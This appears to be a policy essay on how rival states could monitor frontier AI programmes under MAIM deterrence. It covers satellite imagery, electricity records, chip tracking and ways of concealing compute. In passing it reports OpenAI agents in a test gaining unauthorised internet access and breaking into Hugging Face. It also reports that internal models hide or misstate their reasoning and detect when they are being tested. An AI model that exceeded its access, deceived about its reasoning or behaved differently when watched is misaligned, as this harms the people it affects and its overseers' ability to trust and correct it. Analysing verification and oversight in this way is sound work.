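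A state may also want to be visible when there is no arms agreement, because a rival that can't see what the state is doing might attack on suspicion. This matters a great deal in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect that any major power would try to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, because whoever controlled it alone might dominate everyone else. The threatened state might start by covertly degrading training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If all sides expect this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

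The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it needs to see much more of what the rival is doing. A government could hardly miss a nuclear attack, but it could miss a training run. It must notice a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from a harmless one. A state that is holding back also needs its rival to be able to see this, because its restraint won't protect it otherwise.

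In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could monitor AI progress well enough. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, which needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Progress might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Espionage could raise tensions further, since a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its work. American officials might mistake a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service for a bid to build superintelligence, and sabotage it. They might also overlook a new design until it was too late.

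Other critics doubt that the threat would work for long, or at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make big data centres unnecessary, so they think deterrence could only slow AI down for a while. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM has no equivalent of a nuclear attack, a clear red line that everyone would recognise.

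Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They do propose a red line, AI research that runs without human involvement, and they say most projections put superintelligence months or years beyond it, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They also think deterrence would give states a reason to accept verification that they would otherwise put off.

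Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM is not the only source of danger, but this doesn't show that governments could see well enough to make threats of sabotage reliable. Their red line is hard to observe, because AI that does research by itself can run on the same chips, in the same buildings, as AI that answers customers' questions. Still, if their critics are right about how easily governments could misread each other, even someone who thinks MAIM is a bad idea has a reason to protect monitoring.

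### Seeing and targeting

A government that lets a rival watch its data centres may also help the rival attack them. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that transparency can reduce a rival's suspicions while increasing its ability to attack. Mueller adds that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

Data centres can be targets in war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that drones or missiles hit all three, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. The attacks disrupted banking and payments. An article on Georgia Tech's website describes them as the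 first time a country has deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

Iran found these buildings without an arms control agreement. If an attacker already knows where a site is, satellite pictures of the outside add little. Details of the inside could help much more, such as which cooling plant or power connection would shut down the whole site if it failed, or which hall holds the most important training run. Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspections of civilian factories can give an adversary wartime targets and openings for peacetime sabotage.

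The objection is hardest to answer for an undeclared facility, because secrecy about its location may be its main protection.

Supporters of MAIM rely on the vulnerability. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable to each other". That may discourage a rush to build superintelligence, but it could also tempt a rival to strike a project that is no threat. India and Pakistan dealt with a similar problem by signing an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, which they list for each other every January. AI powers could make the same promise about declared data centres, but they would then have to give up part of the threat on which MAIM depends.

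### Five tests for a protected method

The five tests below combine these arguments, though none of the works discussed above proposes them as a set. Few methods would do well on all five, so the tests are more useful for comparing methods than for passing or failing them.

1. The method is informative. It should change a rival's estimate of whether strategically significant AI is under development, and do so early enough for the rival to respond. To check a limit, it must help to reach t_min. To give warning, it can be less precise.
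2. It reveals few other secrets. A sensor that answers one question is better than an inspector who can look around. Commercial secrets count here as well as military ones.
3. It gives little help to an attack. The comparison is with what the rival already knows, so a photograph of a known building does better than a plan of its power supply.
4. Nobody can obstruct it unnoticed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that shuts the monitors out gives itself away immediately. If it could feed them false readings instead, its rival would go on trusting a method that had stopped working.
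5. It burdens both sides comparably. The same access can cost two governments very different amounts. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and runs the relevant sites through its military than for one with a free press and civilian owners. By that reasoning, China might give up more than the United States by opening a similar building, although American companies may have more technology worth stealing.

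A method that fails the first test is not worth protecting, but the parties may be able to make up for other failures. If a method reveals too much, they could give the data to a third party that both trust, which would report only whether each side has complied. If one side could secretly tamper with a method, a second method might expose the tampering. If a method burdens one side more, the other could accept a heavier burden from another method on the list.

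## What would monitoring have to reveal about an AI programme?

A rival government would most like to know whether a strategically significant system is close. Nothing measures that directly, but such a system is likely to come with other signs. The developer needs chips and electricity, usually runs a long training computation, and uses its models in its own research, which then speeds up. At some point a model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. The table lists these signs, starting with the most visible from outside, and gives rough estimates of warning times.

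| Sign | Evidence it leaves | Where the evidence lies | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips and data-centre capacity | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment, chip purchases | Building sites, the electricity grid, customs and company records | Often a year or more |
| A large training run | Thousands of chips working together | Power use, network traffic inside the site, job logs | Weeks to months |
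| AI doing the laboratory's own research | AI-written code, chips assigned to internal work, changes in how staff spend their time | Code repositories, budgets, staff | Months, for someone inside |
| Faster research | Unreleased models that improve more quickly | Internal test results, staff | Uncertain, and shorter as research accelerates |
| A new dangerous capability | Test results, or harm done with the capability | Evaluation records, staff, victims' computers | Little or none |

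New data centres give the longest warning because they take a long time to build and equip. However, they show what a state could do, not what it is doing, and they would give no warning of progress that came from software alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that speeds up its own development in this way, using only chips the developer already has. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's existing chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

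A large training run can take three months or more, so a monitor that recognised one early might have weeks to respond. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. A developer can also keep improving a model after its main training, so there may be no single long run to detect.

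### How small can the research be?

Monitoring large sites is less useful if the important research happens at small ones. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training, that went into two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to calculate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

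*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this result and calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at mid-2025 prices and draw about eight kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

The finding has limits, most of which Barnett points out. The papers report the experiments that worked, so the count leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm an innovation on bigger models. It also leaves out the leading companies' proprietary methods and everything done after pre-training. The capacity of the hardware used for such research has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That would still be a small data centre, but harder to hide than eight chips.

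An idea that works on eight chips may also work less well on eight thousand. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the value of an innovation changes with scale. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). If f is constant, a small experiment is enough to measure the gain. If f grows with C, the gain is modest on a small cluster and the main benefit appears only in large runs.

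Researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They estimated by extrapolation that 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to Transformers and a later change in how developers balance model size against training data. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models depend heavily on that extrapolation.

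The Transformer is also in Barnett's catalogue of innovations. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. A hidden team might therefore find an equally important idea on equipment that nobody would notice. But the team would probably need a long run on a large cluster to learn how good the idea was, and another long run to exploit it.

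It is unclear whether large experiments will remain necessary once AI does most of the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far extra research labour can replace computing power. Labour replaces it easily in one version of their model but hardly at all in another, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, and the data are too thin to choose between them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might have found methods that make better use of small runs. A state that knows its rivals are watching for large clusters would have a reason to look for such methods.

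### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also reviewed staffing data, employee surveys, the computing used for training, and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

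METR's researchers had unusually good but incomplete access to Anthropic's systems. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that they could use internal systems much as employees do. Lorica notes that for this assessment they did not have unrestricted access to those systems or to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks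 gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, so the evidence that progress has sped up is better than the evidence on how much. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Someone who followed only public releases might have missed the change in the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the scores of public models are compatible with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The scores no longer fit that pattern once Anthropic's internal models are included.

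Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover the reasons for attributing the continued acceleration mainly to AI, as well as a wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up.

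This is the transparency–security trade-off in a commercial setting, since the records that best show how fast a laboratory is moving may also help a competitor catch up. Anthropic invited these evaluators and could edit what they published. It would not trust a foreign government or be able to veto what that government published, so the government should expect to see less.

A company's public statements may not show how much AI is speeding up its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*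 (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two versions of the report do not contradict each other, but a rival that read only the public one would have had less reason for alarm.

### Why faster progress is a late sign

Even an accurate measure of progress can understate what has changed inside a laboratory. Capability depends on both the computing used for training and the quality of the algorithms. Cotra reasons that if AI assistance improves only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of four to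 nine (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic employees informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a laboratory may have changed greatly by the time its overall progress doubles.

Records of how a laboratory uses AI could give earlier warning than its results. Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover such internal use or do not specify what companies must report.

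Faster research would also give less warning as it accelerated. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about eighteen months if AI fully automated the research, returns to research stayed at past levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so more than two years' worth would occur during an assessment as long as METR's.

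### Models that outsiders have not used

Public releases are an even poorer guide to dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said in November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

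Outsiders have learned a little about what unreleased models can do, mostly because companies published the results. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders also learned from an accident. Chan and colleagues recount that about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face learned what the agents could do only after the break-in.

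A public release comes after training and often after months of internal use, and the developer decides when it happens. Developers have the most reason to hold back the models that would most worry a rival, because those models are dangerous or valuable for research. A gap between releases could mean that progress has stalled or that the newest models are too powerful to sell. A secret government project might never release anything.

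Access to a model would not necessarily show whether it has dangerous capabilities. Scher notes that researchers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Even the developer may therefore discover a dangerous capability late.

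### What a rival can track from outside

A rival outside the programme can steadily track only the growth of chips and data centres, and it may still miss hidden or small sites. At a known site, the rival may be able to infer a large training run from power use and other activity, though serving customers can look much the same. It can only guess at how a laboratory uses AI, how fast the research is going and what the newest model can do, unless someone inside provides information.

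People are currently the main source of this information. Scher thinks whistleblowers and conventional intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to find a covert project. The number of researchers who matter is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for intelligence services to follow many of them. But intelligence services can't recruit an AI system that can do the research, and a project that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants.

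Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because, once AI can do the research, a covert project may need only chips. The number of chips would then be a worse guide to how capable a rival's systems were, since the same number could achieve more. But finding the chips would be more important, because they would be the only essential ingredient left that takes up much space or power.

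## What can satellites and aircraft see?

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. At most large sites, the cooling equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. An analyst can use that equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, and then use the power estimate to work out roughly how many chips there are.

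### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses satellite images to identify AI data centres and estimate their cooling capacity. Its analysts learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They then check satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, they can count the fans on each cooling unit. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and size of the fans into megawatts of cooling.

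The model's estimate of cooling closely matched a permit for a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, as listed in the permit, implies about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing equipment in each building at only 79 MW. Even an accurate figure for cooling can therefore be a poor guide to computing, perhaps because some of the cooling is spare.

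OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a better example of the whole calculation. Epoch had six sources for its power capacity, some based on direct reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The 147 MW includes the power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch usually assumes that a site like this needs 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, which leaves 105 MW for computing.
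2. The site uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have a rated power of about 1.2 kilowatts each. Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network, giving about 2.1 kilowatts per chip and 50,000 chips per building.
3. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each building has about 125,000 H100-equivalents. The site has eight buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and therefore about a million H100-equivalents.

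Epoch's own estimate, in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, is 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 MW of computing equipment.

Most sites have fewer sources, so the error is larger. A cooling system's real capacity could in theory be half or twice what the model predicts, but the model's results have been between 77% and 118% of figures from other sources. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. This may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same figures. At Abilene, a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of about 730,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling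 towers.

The analyst also has to know or guess which chips are inside. Epoch estimates that three of the Omaha buildings have 79 MW of computing equipment each, but that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in 2026 with newer chips, has 111,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses Huawei's less efficient chips. With the chips used at Abilene, the same power would support about 210,000. An analyst who was wrong about which chips China had obtained could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6, even with a perfect estimate of the power.

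Imagery is more reliable for following construction. At Horinger, builders began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so a government watching the site would have had about 20 months' notice. Images can also show that a company's claims are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

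### What heat adds

Photographs are better at showing that a data centre exists than that it is in use. Moving fan blades left coloured smears in images of Horinger, from which Epoch concluded that buildings there were running. At one building, it also relied on cars parked outside. On another date, it took vapour above the cooling towers as a sign that they were still working. The Federation of American Scientists, however, thinks that cars show only that staff are probably on site, and that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to following a site's operations.

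A thermal camera gives more direct evidence. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports a drone survey of a 50 MW building at a site called Vineland, with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units were in place across the roof but were uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in showing that it works, but it would be hard to misinterpret cooling units that are all cold.

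Satellites see less detail than drones, which fly close to the building. The thermal camera on the Landsat-8 satellite has a resolution of 100 metres, too coarse to pick out individual cooling units. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and works day and night. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful detail at data centres, but treats this as a subject for future research. Military satellites may already do better.

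Repeated thermal images might also show how much of its capacity a site is using. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically average 60–80%. A site that stayed near its maximum for three months would be worth a closer look, although heavy customer demand could also be the cause.

### How small a site can a satellite find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

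Cooling equipment can help distinguish a large AI site from an ordinary building. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Sites with 1,000 H100s more often use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

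The only direct test they cite is of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster. No site was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range recognition begins to fail.

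Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. The second omission matters more. Suppose a country has 100 data centres above 10 MW and 50,000 other large buildings. A classifier that found every data centre but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce 600 candidates, 500 of them false alarms. Many of the 100 correctly identified sites would not be AI data centres either, since by one estimate the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW in 2023.

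Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this single analysis. They say the analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in open research.

The 10 MW figure may also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. The figure is therefore better evidence of the size at which satellites can confirm a suspected data centre than of the size at which they could find an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could identify even very large data centres without already knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI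 expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Epoch's catalogue provides only indirect evidence. The early version that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered 15% of frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It now lists 96 sites, most of them in the United States. The increase shows how much a small civilian group can find when it looks harder, but it is weak evidence about hidden sites, because Epoch depends heavily on news reports, permits and company statements, which a secret project would avoid.

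The limit also changes as chips improve, because satellites detect a site's cooling, which depends on its power use rather than its computing capacity. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100s, but it would support about 38,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch projects for a building due to open in Omaha in early 2028. A list that included detection of every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would soon overstate what can be detected.

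All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They have not tested this range. Their only numerical check uses ownership records, which they think leave about a million chips unaccounted for. This limits a hidden cluster to ten times the top of their range. They describe concealment as under-investigated and very uncertain.

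### Under water, underground and in orbit

Some writers worry that a state could hide its chips from satellites by putting them on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could train a frontier model there and whether a monitor would notice.

Underwater data centres exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates modules off Hainan, and its second module added about 400 servers in 2025. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150–200 MW, several hundred times what Microsoft's capsule used.

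The main problem for a data centre at sea would be repairs. Power and cooling would be easier, since undersea cables already carry more electricity than it would need and the sea is cold. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults need someone to unplug, clean or replace a part. Teague and colleagues think that a wealthy state could make up for the lack of repairs with a great deal of spare equipment, but this would be expensive and slow, and the state would have to care more about secrecy than efficiency.

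A monitor would have trouble finding such a site once it was running. Visible light and radar do not reach that far down, and in most coastal waters the heat would disperse before it warmed the surface by more than the temperature usually varies. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, but they would probably have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, and wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

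Construction would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a large site would need. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels. Satellites can observe both the ships and the shipyards. Repair ships would also keep returning after the site opened. The detection estimates are rough calculations rather than field tests, but the argument about ships and shipyards doesn't depend on them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state bent on cheating would find it much easier to build underground or to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

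The evidence on underground sites is thinner, although the threat is probably greater because technicians can reach the chips and builders can pass off the excavation as mining or civil engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten think that vibration sensors could help to detect underground activity, but the sensors must be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion but could not be used to search a whole country. Neither they nor Teague and colleagues report any attempt to find an underground data centre. A satellite might detect digging, deliveries, power lines or waste heat, but how often it would do so is not publicly known.

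Orbital data centres would be hard to hide. A 10 MW cluster would need about 25,000 square metres of solar panels, assuming they convert 30% of the sunlight into electricity, and other countries routinely track far smaller objects in orbit. An operator could spread the chips over many satellites, but each would still be visible. It would be difficult to tell what the chips were computing. The Chinese examples in China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* are modest: satellites that process their own images and an AI assistant on a space station.

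### What an image cannot show

A large building with a lot of cooling may have nothing to do with AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW, and like AI data centers, these use power steadily day and night. Even at a confirmed AI site, Epoch often can't tell which company is using the chips, because the rental agreements are secret. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of equipment a hall will hold. But no image shows whether the chips are training a model or doing work for customers, which model they are training, or what that model can do.

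Counting sites one at a time can also mislead, because a developer can train one model across several data centres. Ten buildings that are each too small to attract attention might together provide as much computing power as a large one. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory rather than on spotting secret data centres, although tracking chips requires much more cooperation. Baker and colleagues still consider satellite and aerial images useful in the search for hidden sites, especially when combined with inspections of suspicious ones.

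### Satellites or aircraft?

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimetres across. In 2025, campaigners in Memphis, Tennessee, used a flight over xAI's Colossus data centre to count 35 gas turbines. The company had sought permits for only 15 and began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite could also have counted them. When checking a known site, an aircraft often provides a better image than a satellite but the same kind of information.

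The legal difference is greater, because an aircraft needs permission to fly over another country and a satellite does not. The Memphis flight was possible because American airspace is open to private pilots, and a foreign group could hardly arrange the same flight over Horinger. The table applies the five tests for a protected method to satellites and aircraft.

| Test | Satellites | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
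| Informative | Good for construction and approximate capacity, poor for small or hidden sites and for what the chips are doing | Better detail and heat readings at a suspected site, but no better at showing what the chips are doing |
| Reveals few other secrets | Adds little to what rivals can already photograph | May also expose military sites along the route |
| Gives little help to an attack | Shows outdoor equipment that a rival can probably see already | May show which cooling and power equipment is in use |
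| Hard to obstruct unnoticed | The operator will notice lost images, but may not know whether the cause was deliberate | A refused flight is obvious, but the host could prepare a site before an announced one |
| Burdens both sides comparably | Fairly even, since the United States and China both have reconnaissance satellites | Probably heavier for China, which restricts its airspace more |

Satellites do well on most of these tests because they are already overhead, so a promise not to interfere with them would expose almost nothing new. They do poorly on the first test because they can't rule out that a rival has hidden data centres.

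Aircraft would be most useful for a closer look at a particular building after a satellite image had raised questions about it. These flights would require more than a promise not to interfere. The watched state would have to open its airspace, as the members of the Open Skies treaty did, and agree on routes, advance notice and cameras.

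## What can be monitored only with the watched state's help?

A satellite can monitor a state without its help, as long as nobody attacks the satellite. Other kinds of monitoring work only if someone in that state hands over records, lets a chip respond to a signal or admits inspectors. A state can obstruct a power sensor or a resident inspector only after agreeing to accept one. To leave the monitoring unimpeded, it must then keep to that agreement, without falsifying the readings or cutting off access.

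Electricity records are the least intrusive of these methods, and chip tracking is somewhat more intrusive. Equipment and inspectors inside data centres are the most intrusive, but they can show much more clearly what the chips are doing.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use far more electricity by day than by night. A data centre runs around the clock, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching utility records for large, constant loads. A site with 10,000 H100s would show up as a steady 10 MW load.

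Many other customers have the same pattern. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run day and night, and large hospitals and university campuses also draw power continuously. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI sites because they are also halls full of hot processors, and the 137 American mines mentioned earlier average 75 MW of capacity. Smaller data centres have even more look-alikes. A 1 MW data centre resembles a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration, and a 100 kW one is among millions of ordinary customers.

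Electricity records are most useful in combination with satellite images. The images can rule out smelters, which use a lot of power but look very different from data centres, and the records can rule out ordinary warehouses, which don't draw 10 MW overnight. In the earlier example, a satellite search wrongly flagged 500 buildings. If one in twenty of those had a steady load of 10 MW, checking electricity records would cut the false alarms to 25.

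A foreign government can't openly search utilities' records unless the utilities cooperate, and it would have to trust what they sent. Two state-owned companies run most of China's grid, so Beijing could edit the records before passing them on. The United States has around 3,000 utilities, so falsifying their records would be harder to organise, but collecting them would take longer.

A state could also avoid the records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively easy at any scale, and note that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity could make it look normal. But generators can be detected too, as campaigners showed when they counted gas turbines in Memphis. It might work better to put the chips on the same site as another large electricity user. A large aluminium smelter can draw 500 MW, so 10 MW of chips there would add only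 2%.

Complete utility records would expose much that is unrelated to AI, such as which arms factories are busy and which substations supply them. The parties could reduce this exposure by having utilities answer questions only about particular addresses, such as those that look suspicious in satellite images. The meters already exist, so this arrangement could begin almost as soon as the two governments agreed.

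### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. They would first locate each chip, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep it under observation.

Frontier chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and no other company can match TSMC in the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible. If they are right, a complete registry of new chips would leave only older chips to search for.

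Such a registry would show how much computing power a state has and how fast the total is growing, without guesswork about which chips are inside a building. The monitor would compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number installed, in transit or scrapped. But even a 1% error in the count of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips could mean that about 200,000 were missing, enough for twenty sites with 10,000 chips each.

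A chip can also help to prove where it is after it leaves the factory:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres from a server for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Network congestion or a deliberate delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so only a quick reply is good evidence of a chip's location. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips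 smuggled to China*, expects the method to identify which country a chip is in.

All this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could install it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond promptly while the chip itself was used in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against tampering.

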